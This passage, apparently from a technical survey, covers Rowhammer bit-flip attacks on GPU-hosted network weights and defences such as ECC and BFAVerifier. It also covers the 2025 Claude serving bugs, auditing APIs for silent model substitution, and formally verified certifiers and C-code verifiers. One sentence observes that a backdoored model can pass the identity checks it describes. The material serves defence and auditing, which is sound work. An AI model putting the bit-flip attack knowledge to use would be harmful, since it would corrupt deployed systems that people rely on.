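The standard defence is error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra check bits alongside the data. The A6000 appears to use one check byte for each group of 16 data bytes, which holds 16 int8 weights. The code corrects any single flipped bit in a group and detects any two. If three or more bits flip, it may change the wrong bit and report no error.

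ECC's check bytes take up about 6% of the memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar found that ECC reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12% and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. They considered this a reasonable overhead, since ECC would have corrected every flip they produced. Many systems nevertheless leave ECC off by default, and some cloud providers let customers disable it.

A stronger attack has since weakened this defence. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested four NVIDIA workstation GPUs with ECC off and found 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 per gigabyte in the 2025 experiment. The flips included 387 pairs that ECC could detect but not repair, and two triples that it could neither detect nor repair. With ECC on, the A6000 had about one unrepairable error an hour, and each one forced a reset. The GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting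 an error, so a program could still use the corrupted data. The team also observed triple flips that ECC silently "corrected" to the wrong value.

NVIDIA still recommends ECC but, according to OSG (2026), a computing network for researchers, warns against treating it as a complete defence. NVIDIA also advises operators to isolate the GPU from the host computer's memory, review who shares each GPU and monitor the number of corrected errors.

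Researchers have demonstrated Rowhammer bit flips mainly in workstation GPUs with GDDR6 memory. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the GPUThor researchers found no flips in HBM, the memory in most data-centre GPUs, or in the newer GDDR7. This does not prove that either type is immune. HBM on recent GPUs, for example, has built-in error correction that can hide single flips from a test.

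### Checking weights and limiting activations

Software can also check the weights while the network runs. The simplest check stores the sum of each group of weights and recalculates it from time to time. For example, the int8 weights 40, −25 and 85 sum to 100. If the sign bit of 85 flips, the sum becomes −28 and the check fails. But if one flip turns 40 into 56 and another turns 85 into 69, the sum is still 100 and the check passes.

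A cryptographic hash would catch the second case but takes more computation. The 2026 paper *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* cites HASHTAG, a method that uses hash signatures to detect faults during operation. The total computation for any such check depends on how often it runs. If a server checks all the weights once a minute, a corrupted network can answer requests for up to a minute before the check detects the fault.

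Another approach, *SANAI* (2026), stores error-correcting information in the network's less important weights, so it needs no extra memory. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, almost all of the potential damage came from 1% of the weights. Protecting the layers that contain them, about a quarter of the model, kept accuracy at 95.0% even when 6% of the bits in those layers flipped. The experiment assumed that no bits flipped in the weights holding the error-correcting information, but an attacker might flip those too.

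Range limits reduce the effects of a flipped bit without correcting it. Engineers record the usual range of each layer's activations, say 0 to 10, and clamp anything outside it. An activation of 10³⁸ then becomes 10, which is still wrong but no longer overwhelms every other value. Clamping would not catch the int8 flip described earlier, because a product of −1.29 instead of 2.55 is not unusually large. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) tested this defence on faults in the processor's arithmetic and assumed that ECC already protected the memory, so it offers little evidence about corrupted weights. Clamps can also change the network's output when no bit has flipped, because a legitimate activation of 12 becomes 10. A verifier therefore has to analyse the network with the clamps in place.

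### Proofs that allow for flips

All these defences reduce the chance that a flip reaches the output. BFAVerifier instead tries to prove that it would not matter. For a set of inputs S and a class c, it asks whether

class(N′(x)) = c for every x in S and every N′,

where N′ is any network that results from flipping at most n bits in one parameter of the original network N. Setting n to zero gives the ordinary robustness question.

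One could build every possible N′ and verify each separately. An 8-bit parameter has 8 possible single-bit flips and 162 possible combinations of one to four flips, so checking all 162 for each parameter in a network with 129,900 parameters would take about 21 million verifier runs.

BFAVerifier avoids most of this work by covering many flips at once. It replaces a parameter with a range that contains every value the flips could produce, then passes both the input range and the parameter range through the network. For example, flipping one bit of 85 can give −43, 21, 69, 81, 84, 87, 93 or 117, so the range runs from −43 to 117. At a scale of 0.01, that is −0.43 to 1.17.

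Suppose a score is 0.85x + 0.5, with x between 0 and 1, and the property is that the score stays positive. The weight's range goes down to −0.43, so the score is at least −0.43 + 0.5 = 0.07, and no single flip in the weight can break the property. But the bias is stored as 50, and flipping its sign bit gives 50 − 128 = −78, or −0.78. The score at x = 0 is then −0.78, so the property fails. The tool therefore has to repeat the analysis for every parameter.

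The range also contains values that no flip can produce, such as 0, so the analysis may fail to prove a property that is true. BFAVerifier then splits the range into smaller ones. It passes any parameters that remain undecided to an exact solver, which either completes the proof or finds a harmful flip. On a sample of parameters from 8-bit networks, the range method took about 15 GPU-hours, compared with 488 for checking each flip separately, and proved almost the same set of parameters safe.

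Flipping at most four bits in a single parameter was often enough to break a safety property that had been proved for an aircraft collision avoidance controller. Zhang, Huang and colleagues took 55 combinations of an 8-bit controller and a safety property that a verifier had proved for the intact weights. They tested each combination with up to one, two and four flipped bits in a single parameter, which made 165 tasks. BFAVerifier found flips that broke the property in 133 tasks, proved 14 safe and ran out of time on 18.

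Larger digit classifiers did better. The table gives the results for two networks with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, over 360 tasks each.

| Parameters | Proved safe | Harmful flip found | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 109,700 | 316 | 10 | 34 |
| 129,900 | 296 | 10 | 54 |

The range analysis took about 12 minutes per task for a single exact image and 34 minutes when the pixels could also vary. The timeouts came mainly at the largest input radius. The networks in these tests were the largest for which the tool checked every parameter. For larger networks, with up to 6 million parameters, Zhang, Huang and colleagues checked only a random sample, which cannot rule out a harmful flip in the parameters they did not check. A 7-billion-parameter language model is about 54,000 times larger than the biggest network they checked in full.

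The method suits integer weights best, because in fp32 the range for a single weight could extend to 10³⁸, and almost no property would hold over that range. Zhang, Huang and colleagues argue that attacking a floating-point network is a more practical way to assess it, because the attacks almost always succeed.

A range analysis that proves only some parameters safe can still be useful. In the aircraft controllers, it proved between 98.0% and 99.9% of the parameters safe on average, so an engineer could limit run-time checks to the rest. The vulnerable parameters tended to lie in the early layers of the aircraft controllers but in the middle layers of the small digit classifiers, so the engineer would need to repeat the analysis for each network.

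The main weakness is the assumption that the flips affect only one parameter. Zhang, Huang and colleagues justified it in 2025 by observing that the most common attack tools could typically cause only one flip. At the lowest rate in the *GPUThor* experiments, a 7-gigabyte model would contain about half a million flippable bits. ECC would repair most of these flips, but a triple flip that it miscorrects can damage several of the 16 weights in a group at once, which a one-parameter proof does not cover. Extending the proof to any two parameters would mean checking about 8.4 billion pairs in the 129,900-parameter network. Zhang, Huang and colleagues leave grouping those pairs efficiently to future work.

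## Updates, routing and substitution in served models

People who use a model through a company's API (the interface programs use to send it requests) know the model only by its name and address. They cannot see the weights, number format, system prompt or hardware, and the company can change any of these without changing the name. A safety evaluation from last month may therefore describe a different system from the one now running.

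Providers have ordinary reasons to make changes, such as faster software, responses to new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and cheaper quantized weights (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*). Other changes are accidents or sabotage. In 2025, the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X ran three times with an altered system prompt. Two of these incidents were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

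### Claude's faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Google's TPUs, NVIDIA's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. According to the company's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), three overlapping bugs degraded some of Claude's answers.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, about 0.8% at first, went to servers that engineers had set up for a coming version with a much longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests among servers, sent many more to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users kept getting worse answers. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least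 one misrouted message. On Google's cloud service, fewer than 0.0004% of requests were affected, so the risk depended on where a customer bought access.

The second bug came from a misconfiguration of the TPU servers on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

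The third bug affected how the next token was chosen. Claude's models calculated token probabilities in bf16, but the TPU's vector units work in fp32, and the XLA compiler converts some operations to fp32 to save time. The most likely token could therefore differ between steps. In a simplified example, one step records the highest probability as 0.2003 in fp32, while another rounds the same token's probability to 0.2002 in bf16. A filter that keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.2003 would then discard the most likely token.

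In December 2024, engineers saw the most likely token disappear and added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a compiler bug. To save time, the servers used an approximate top-k operation, which is supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens. The compiled version returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the fault appeared also depended on which operations ran before and after the top-k operation, and on whether debugging tools were switched on.

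The table combines the postmortem's dates with those in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the notices it posted for customers during the incident.

| Fault | Start | Fix or rollback | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | 4 September | 30 |
| Corrupted tokens | 25 August | 2 September | 8 |
| Top-k, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 26 August | 4 September | 9 |
| Top-k, Claude Opus 3 | 26 August | 12 September | 17 |

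Anthropic corrected the routing rules, but the fix did not reach every platform until 18 September. It rolled back the TPU configuration and added a test for unexpected characters. For the third bug, it rolled back the new code, switched to an exact top-k and moved more operations to fp32, which made the service slightly less efficient.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The small share of affected requests must also have made detection harder. If 0.8% of the requests in a 1,000-question test go to the wrong server, the model can lose at most eight correct answers, or 0.8 points, while chance alone moves a score of around 80% by about 1.3 points.

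Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change. Each bug also had different symptoms on different platforms. Willison (2025) points out that Anthropic's privacy controls were another obstacle, because they keep engineers from reading most conversations unless users submit them as feedback. Anthropic said that users' detailed reports helped it find the bugs, and promised more sensitive evaluations, run continuously on its production systems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who criticised the apparent lack of unit tests and thought Anthropic was relying too much on evaluations.

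All three faults lay in the servers, so comparing the weight files with the originals would have found nothing wrong.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

A product can also change while the model behind it stays the same. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three product changes and stated that the API was unaffected.

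- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten long waits. It reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the deletion then repeated at every turn, so Claude kept working but lost track of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
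- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer, unless the task needed more. A later test showed a 3% drop in quality, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The length limit had passed several weeks of internal testing, but that testing used a narrower set of evaluations. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated display change hid it from most of Anthropic's tests. Many employees also used a different build from the public one.

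An evaluation of the same models through the API would have stayed valid there but would not have covered Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) also reports that users found Claude Code sending some tasks to Haiku, a smaller model, and that this was visible only in detailed logs. Tests run through such a product may therefore partly measure a different model from the one intended.

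### How often hosted models change

In an early comparison, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) ran benchmarks on different versions of ChatGPT. Chauvin and colleagues point out that those versions were known to be different and that the method needed thousands of queries, which makes it too expensive for continuous monitoring.

One method for detecting changes to a served model sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary a little between requests, so the method compares averages over 24 hourly readings with averages over the next 24. In laboratory tests it usually detected a single step of further training.

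They monitored 189 endpoints (each is one model at one provider) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per endpoint per year. All but three involved open-weight models. Two of the four providers they asked did not reply, and the other two declined to give details, so most of the changes remain unconfirmed. The method cannot distinguish new weights from new kernels. Also, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, return probabilities.

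*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) detects changes to a model using only its output text. The method looks for prompts on which the top two tokens are practically tied, so that at temperature 0 the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and one of the tokens disappears from the output. This makes the prompts very sensitive detectors, although their near-zero margins are bad for a proof.

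Over 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, this method found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect of requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

### Testing whether an endpoint serves the claimed model

If a model's weights are public, an auditor can run them and compare the results with a provider's. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test to check whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source.

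The auditor first chooses about 25 prompts and collects an average of ten answers to each from the reference weights and ten from the API. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test then calculates

D = (average similarity within the reference answers) + (average similarity within the API answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets).

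Suppose the reference returns "founded in London" and "founded in Paris", and the API returns "based in London" and "based in Paris". Counting each word as a token, the two answers within each set agree at two positions. Across the sets, the four pairs agree at 2, 1, 1 and 2 positions, an average of 1.5. So D = 2 + 2 − (2 × 1.5) = 1. If both sets came from the same model, D would be 0 on average.

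Four answers are far too few to rule out chance. With hundreds of answers, the auditor can pool the two sets, then repeatedly split the pool at random and recalculate D. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a D at least as large as the original, the auditor concludes that the sources differ. An endpoint that serves the claimed model then has at most a 5% chance of failing the test.

In simulations with quantized and watermarked models, the test detected the change in a median of 77.4% of trials. It was much weaker when the only change was from fp32 to fp16. It also detected every swap between different models, except within the Llama family, where it detected about three quarters.

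In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that served Meta's Llama models. They accepted either fp32 or fp16 as faithful and still found that the outputs of 11 endpoints differed from those of Meta's weights. The test does not identify the cause of a difference. For example, Perplexity's answers seemed less varied than the reference's, which could be due to either a different sampling setting or different weights.

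### Resellers and partial substitution

Resellers have a financial reason to substitute a cheaper model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the official API is unavailable. They found 187 academic papers that had used such services.

They tested 24 endpoints from three resellers with a fingerprinting tool, which compares a model's answers to set questions with those of known models. Eleven matched a different model from the one advertised. Two sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Such a match is evidence of substitution but does not prove it. In a check with known substitutions, the tool missed 5% of them, and Gao and colleagues' test missed 18.67%.

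The differences affected safety results. On one set of disguised harmful requests, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while the resellers' versions scored about 0.67, so a researcher who used a reseller would have underestimated the official model's risk. The fingerprinting tool identified this model correctly at all three resellers, yet the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was 83.8% on the official API and about 37% through the resellers, so passing an identity test evidently does not guarantee the same behaviour.

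*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) detects substitution of models whose weights are secret by asking about obscure facts. It uses only questions that the official API answers the same way every time, even if wrongly, because other models are less likely to give the same answers. The method caught all 155 substitutions tested among 16 models and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. In the field, it flagged 7 of 28 resold endpoints.

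A provider can also replace only some of the answers. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, point out that honest providers use different temperatures, default prompts and repetition penalties, so a fair test has to tolerate these differences. When they calibrated two earlier tests this way, neither ever detected a provider that replaced 10% of answers, given 200 requests. The two were Gao and colleagues' test and the one from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which ranks each API answer among many answers from a local copy of the model.

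Their own method scores how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. It adjusts for the provider's settings by fitting one temperature to the whole batch, then counts the answers that are still highly surprising. For the main substitute in each setting, it detected 10% substitution in 33% to 100% of trials, depending on the model and answer length. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its developer with default settings, the method detected it in at most 7% of trials, even when the older release wrote a quarter of the answers.

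### Tying evidence to a particular model

If the provider cooperates, stronger methods can link an evaluation to the model that runs. They can establish which model is running but not that its weights are safe, so a model with a hidden backdoor can pass all of these checks.

**Version pinning** means that the provider offers a fixed model name, often with a date, and promises to keep the same model behind it. OpenAI's `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` is one such name, and Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in the model between June and December 2025. Pinning alone doesn't let users verify that the model is unchanged, so they have to trust the provider. It also may not cover the servers, where the faults of August 2025 arose.

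A developer can hash a model's weights and sign the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then verify that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. This helps people who download open weights, but API users never receive the file, and the signature does not show which file the server loaded.

**Hardware attestation** uses a protected area of a chip, called a trusted execution environment. The chip hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a key that its manufacturer installed. A remote user can compare this hash with the expected one. If the software also checks the hash of the weights, a match is evidence that both the code and the weights are the expected ones. This evidence depends on the chip being secure and on somebody having examined the software. Attestation would not have exposed the faulty top-k code, because Anthropic had deployed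 that code itself.

**Cryptographic proof of inference** gives the strongest assurance. The server proves that a particular output is the result of applying a specified calculation to the input and to weights with a known fingerprint, and the user can check the proof without seeing the weights. The network must usually be rewritten in integer arithmetic, so the proof applies to the rewritten network. Proofs are also slow. According to Chauvin and colleagues, one system takes several minutes per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model.

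A less demanding option is for an auditor to repeat the calculation. *DiFR* (2025) checks a server's output against a reference model that uses the same random seed, the number that determines the random choices during sampling. Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and the seed produces the random number 0.35. Any number below 0.6 selects A, so an honest server should return A. If rounding shifts the probability of A to 0.6001, only random numbers between 0.6 and 0.6001 would select a different token. Almost every token from an honest server should therefore match, whereas a test of distributions has to collect many answers to estimate how often each one occurs. The auditor needs a copy of the weights, so only the developer of a closed model, or somebody it trusts with the weights, can run this check.

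## Proving properties of the code that runs

One way to close the gap between the theoretical model and the deployed one is to prove the property for the program that actually runs. Researchers have done this for parts of the program, including the software that issues robustness certificates and the C code of small networks. Some now want to redesign the chip's arithmetic to match the proof.

### Verified certifiers

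A certifier is a program, so a bug in it can produce false certificates even if the mathematics behind it is correct. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three such faults in a certifier that Leino and colleagues had published.

The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the margin between two classes can change as the input moves. Suppose the margin is 3 and L is 5. Moving the input by 0.3 changes the margin by at most 1.5, so the class cannot change. The certifier calculates L by multiplying the largest factors by which the layers can each stretch a vector.

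Leino's certifier estimates these factors by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. Stopping early therefore gives an L that is too small and a certificate that covers too large a distance. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks built to have a small L, treats this as a design problem in several methods, not just a bug in one program.

The program also had an ordinary bug. To avoid dividing by zero, it added a billionth to the length of a vector and divided by the sum. If a layer has very small weights, the billionth can be larger than the length, which makes the estimate of L far too small.

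Tobler and colleagues exploited this with a digit classifier that nobody had trained for robustness. They repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which leaves the network's function essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported that the network was correct and robust on 98.42% of the 10,000 test images, for changes to an image of up to 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found changes within that limit that altered the network's answer for 8,682 of the certified images.

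The certifier also approved any output whose scores were all equal, although a tie is the least robust result possible. Third, rounding could turn L into exactly 0 for a network with tiny weights, and the certifier would then approve every input at every distance.

Their replacement is written in Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that checks code against a specification. Here the specification requires that whenever the program returns "certified", no input within the given distance is classified differently. The program calculates with exact fractions and uses Gram iteration, which approaches the stretch factor from above, so stopping early makes the certificate more cautious, not false.

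On a digit classifier, the verified program certified 95.74% of the test images, almost the same as the 95.76% certified by Leino's program. Calculating the constants took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 classifier. This calculation was needed only once per network, and each certificate then took about 8 milliseconds.

Murray's counterexamples to this certifier showed that its proof accounts for rounding in the certifier but not in the network. The proof also covers only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and it assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra.

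Murray's later certifier also covers rounding in the network. The proof assistant Rocq checked its theory, but the Python program that applies the theory is unverified. Users therefore have to choose between this certifier and the earlier one, which is a verified program but treats the network as if it computed without rounding. Murray's theory also requires activation functions that add no rounding, which allows ReLU but excludes the sigmoid.

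### TorchLean

TorchLean, built by George and colleagues, lets users prove properties of a network's definition. The user defines the network in Lean, a language in which a small, trusted program checks every step of a proof. TorchLean turns the definition into a graph whose nodes name operators, such as matrix multiplication or ReLU, and each operator has a precise mathematical meaning in Lean. Each tensor's type includes its shape, so Lean rejects a network with mismatched shapes before it runs.

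The graph does not specify what kind of number it operates on, so it can be evaluated over the real numbers, fp32 or intervals. For example, if a graph adds 16,777,216 to its input and then subtracts 16,777,216, an input of 1 gives a different result in each case.

| Reading | After the addition | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | 16,777,217 | 1 |
| fp32 | 16,777,216 | 0 |
| Intervals with fp32 endpoints, rounded outwards | 16,777,216 to 16,777,218 | 0 to 2 |

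In TorchLean, the exact, fp32 and interval calculations share one definition of the network, so the analysed and executed graphs cannot differ in padding or resizing inside Lean. A conventional pipeline would have a separate program for each calculation, and someone would have to make sure that all three described the same network.

The fp32 reading has two versions. One calculates each result exactly and then rounds it, which makes theorems about rounding easier to prove. The other simulates fp32 bit by bit and can be executed. George and colleagues proved that the two agree on basic arithmetic as long as no result overflows or becomes invalid. Lean also has built-in floating-point numbers, which are much faster, but they are opaque to its proof checker, so nothing can be proved about their results without extra assumptions.

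### Checking other tools' certificates

Finding a tight bound on a network's output can take a long search, but checking a bound is much easier. TorchLean can therefore leave the search to an unverified outside solver. The solver returns a certificate with a range for each neuron and the details of how it derived the final bound. Lean then checks the certificate against the graph.

Suppose the input to a ReLU lies between −1 and 2. Any line αx with a slope α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU, so each is a valid lower bound. Some slopes give much better bounds on the final output than others, and the solver may try many to find a good one. Lean only has to confirm that the chosen slope is between 0 and 1 and repeat the arithmetic. If a bug makes the solver return an invalid bound, the check should fail instead of producing a false theorem.

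George and colleagues tested TorchLean on 30 digit-classifier problems from the annual neural network verification contest. Its simplest method, interval bounds, proved none of them. Its better methods proved 6, and an outside solver proved 13 in about 8 seconds. The solver's results count as theorems about the graph only after Lean checks the certificates. In these tests, Lean's own calculations used its fast built-in numbers, so even the 6 checked results depend on arithmetic that the proof checker cannot inspect.

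Avoiding that dependence makes computation much slower. In another experiment, one stage of refining a small neural controller took 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds with TorchLean's bit-by-bit fp32, roughly 80,000 times as long.

### Where TorchLean's proofs stop

TorchLean can also run networks on a GPU by calling kernels written in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system. Lean's declaration of each kernel gives only its name and the types of its inputs and outputs. TorchLean assumes, but does not prove, that each kernel agrees with the operator's fp32 definition, subject to conditions on data layout, rounding and the order of additions. Engineers can test this agreement.

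FlashAttention is a fast way to calculate attention in tiles. George and colleagues proved that its formula gives the same result as ordinary attention, including the mask that hides later tokens. The proof covers the formula but not the CUDA kernel that implements it, so it would not rule out a kernel that puts a tile in the wrong place and gives the wrong output.

George and colleagues state this boundary openly, and engineers can use the resulting list of assumptions to see which kernels to test. But a network that runs on a GPU still depends on unverified kernels, as it would after a conventional proof.

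### Turning C code into a formula

Small devices such as microcontrollers often run a network as a C program. Unlike an ONNX file, the program specifies the order of every addition, so a software verifier can analyse the calculation itself. One such verifier, the bounded model checker ESBMC, turns a program with a limited number of steps into a logical formula and uses a solver to check whether any input can make the program fail.

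The following program checks that SoftSign never falls as its input rises. `any_float` stands for every possible fp32 number, `assume` restricts the inputs, and `assert` states the property.

```c
float x1 = any_float(), x2 = any_float();
assume(isfinite(x1) && isfinite(x2) && x1 <= x2);
float y1 = x1 / (fabsf(x1) + 1.0f);
float y2 = x2 / (fabsf(x2) + 1.0f);
assert(y1 <= y2);
```

The model checker gives every intermediate result its own variable and writes each operation as a constraint. It then adds the opposite of the property, because it is looking for a failure. If fl(·) means "rounded to fp32", the formula is

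x₁ ≤ x₂, a₁ = fl(|x₁| + 1), y₁ = fl(x₁ / a₁), a₂ = fl(|x₂| + 1), y₂ = fl(x₂ / a₂), y₁ > y₂.

The solver represents each variable as 32 bits and each rounded operation as the logic that produces those bits. Any solution is an actual failure of the program, such as the pair 15 and 15.000003 mentioned earlier. Without the rounding, the formula has no solution, so a verifier that uses real arithmetic would report that the property holds.

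The model checker turns a whole network into a formula in the same way. The layer sizes are constant, so each loop runs a fixed number of times and the model checker can write out every pass. If the solver proves that the formula has no solution, the property holds for every input the program allows.

Software verifiers can also find errors that do not exist in the theoretical model, such as reading beyond the end of an array. Manino, Menezes and colleagues (2023) point out in *NeuroCodeBench* that such faults can produce wrong results, expose sensitive data or corrupt the system.

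### How well software verifiers do

Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 small C programs, giving each verifier 15 minutes per program. The networks in these programs have up to 170,000 parameters, and about half of the properties to be checked are true.

| Verifier | Correct answers | False alarms | False properties declared true |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 |
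| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Only PeSCo declared a false property true in this comparison. That is an unsound proof, which is more serious than a false alarm that wastes an engineer's time. ESBMC had the best record among the verifiers that made no mistakes, but it solved just 18% of the programs. Manino and colleagues all help to develop ESBMC, though they ran it without changes and scored every tool against answers fixed in advance.

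Most of the solved programs contain a single function or layer. Of the 711 programs with a whole network, ESBMC solved 38, all of them very small. In one group, it settled every property of the networks with five inputs, which have up to 322 parameters. In another, it could prove true properties only for networks with hidden layers four neurons wide, which have fewer than 80 parameters. In contrast, verifiers for real-valued networks can handle some robustness problems with more than a million neurons.

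The difference in scale comes partly from the detail in the bit-level formula. Multiplying two fp32 numbers means multiplying two 24-bit significands, which produces 576 single-bit products that the solver must then add up. A real-valued verifier treats multiplication by a fixed weight as one linear term.

The benchmark also shows that results do not always transfer between the two kinds of network. Manino and colleagues converted 208 contest properties with known counterexamples into C, and for two of them no known counterexample worked in the C program. They could not similarly check the 125 contest properties that the benchmark lists as true. Verifiers for real-valued networks produced those answers, so rounding might make some of them false for the C version.

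### The library and the verifier

C's math library provides functions such as the exponential and the hyperbolic tangent. The C standard leaves their accuracy up to each implementation, so a verifier cannot determine their exact results without the library's code. CBMC allowed many of these functions to return almost any value, which explains a large majority of its false alarms.

Manino and colleagues then added the source code of MUSL, a real mathematical library, to the programs. CBMC's false alarms fell from 121 to 25, while its correct answers fell slightly, from 371 to 354. ESBMC did worse because it had more code to analyse, and it produced three false alarms. A proof that includes MUSL's code applies only to devices that use MUSL.

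The software verifier can be wrong too. The 2022 version of ESBMC declared 584 of the benchmark's properties true, and 234 of those were false. The first version of the benchmark revealed the cause, a previously unnoticed mistake in one of ESBMC's algorithms. The 2024 version made no errors. The 2025 version solved 231 programs but declared 10 false properties true, and the 2026 version again made no errors but solved only 114. An engineer who relies on ESBMC should therefore record which version produced the proof, and preferably check the result with another tool.

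### Generated code and compiled programs

C programs for neural networks usually come from a generator. *A C Code Generator for Fast Inference and Simple Deployment* (2020) presents one that writes each operation in plain C, with the weights as constants. The generated code needs only the C math library. Manino and colleagues used two other generators, onnx2c and keras2c, for the networks in their benchmark. A generator can still misread the ONNX file, but its output is ordinary code that people can review and software verifiers can analyse.

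Aircraft software also has to finish on time. ACETONE generates C code for aviation, designed for certification on a single processor core. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) extended it to several cores in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*. They treat the network as a set of tasks, some of which depend on others, and use a constraint solver to assign each task to a core in advance. Suppose two independent tasks take 4 and 3 milliseconds, and a third task that needs both results takes 2. Together they take 9 milliseconds on one core, or 6 on two cores plus the time to pass data between them.

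Aït-Aïssa and colleagues then analysed the worst-case execution time, the longest that any run of the program could take. This analysis does not show that the outputs are correct.

Even a proof about the outputs of the C code would not automatically cover the compiled program. Many compilers can merge a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. Let a = 1 + 2⁻¹² and b = 1 + 2⁻¹¹ in fp32. The exact product a × a is b + 2⁻²⁴, which rounds to b, so a × a − b gives 0 when each operation rounds separately. The merged instruction gives 2⁻²⁴. If the verifier assumed two roundings, the proof describes a slightly different program from the one on the chip. Engineers can switch off this merging, but they then have to trust that the compiler applies the setting.

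None of the tools described here proves a property of the compiled binary. Doing so would require a precise model of the processor's instructions, and the resulting formula would probably be at least as hard to solve as the one for the C code. The alternative is to show that the compiler preserved the meaning of the C program.

### Hardware that matches the proof

Kushner and colleagues want to build a chip whose arithmetic matches the proof, instead of fitting the proof to the chip as the methods above try to do. Their lazy arithmetic calculates only as much of each number as a decision needs, and is intended to give the same decisions as real-number arithmetic. A proof about the theoretical model would then hold for the network on the chip without any allowance for rounding.

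Ordinary binary digits make it difficult for a chip to add two numbers from left to right. If the sum so far is 0.0111, a later carry could change it to 0.1000, so the chip cannot yet determine the first digit after the point. Kushner and colleagues use a system in which a digit can also be −1, so the chip can output 1 as the first digit immediately and correct for it with a later digit. For example, it can write 0.0111, or 7/16, as 1/2 − 1/16, with the digits 1, 0, 0 and −1.

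This suits neural networks because many of their decisions need little information. A ReLU returns 0 for any negative input, so the chip can stop calculating the input once it knows it is negative. In one image classifier, the convolution layers with their ReLUs made 5.29 million comparisons. The first 8-bit part was enough in 99.6% of them, and none needed more than two parts. Max pooling, which picks the largest of several values, needed more than one part in 18.3% of its comparisons. The longest took 1,151 parts because the two values were exactly equal, and no shorter calculation could show this.

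The planned hardware is a systolic array, a grid of simple units in which each unit does a small calculation and passes the result to a neighbour. Kushner and colleagues also propose building three copies of the circuits for the leading parts, so that a single flipped bit would not change them. A finished chip would still need a proof that its circuits implement the arithmetic correctly. Integer networks do not need such a chip, because the solvers described earlier already model their arithmetic exactly.

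### What each method still trusts

The table shows which parts of a deployed system a user must still trust under each method. "Kernels" here means the routines that carry out the network's operations, including the C code of a network on a small device.

| Method | Input handling | Compiler | Kernels | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobler and colleagues' certifier | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted, and assumed to calculate exactly | Trusted |
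| Murray's certifier | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted to follow standard rounding, in any order | Trusted |
| TorchLean with GPU kernels | Trusted unless it is part of the graph | Trusted | Trusted to match the definitions in Lean | Trusted |
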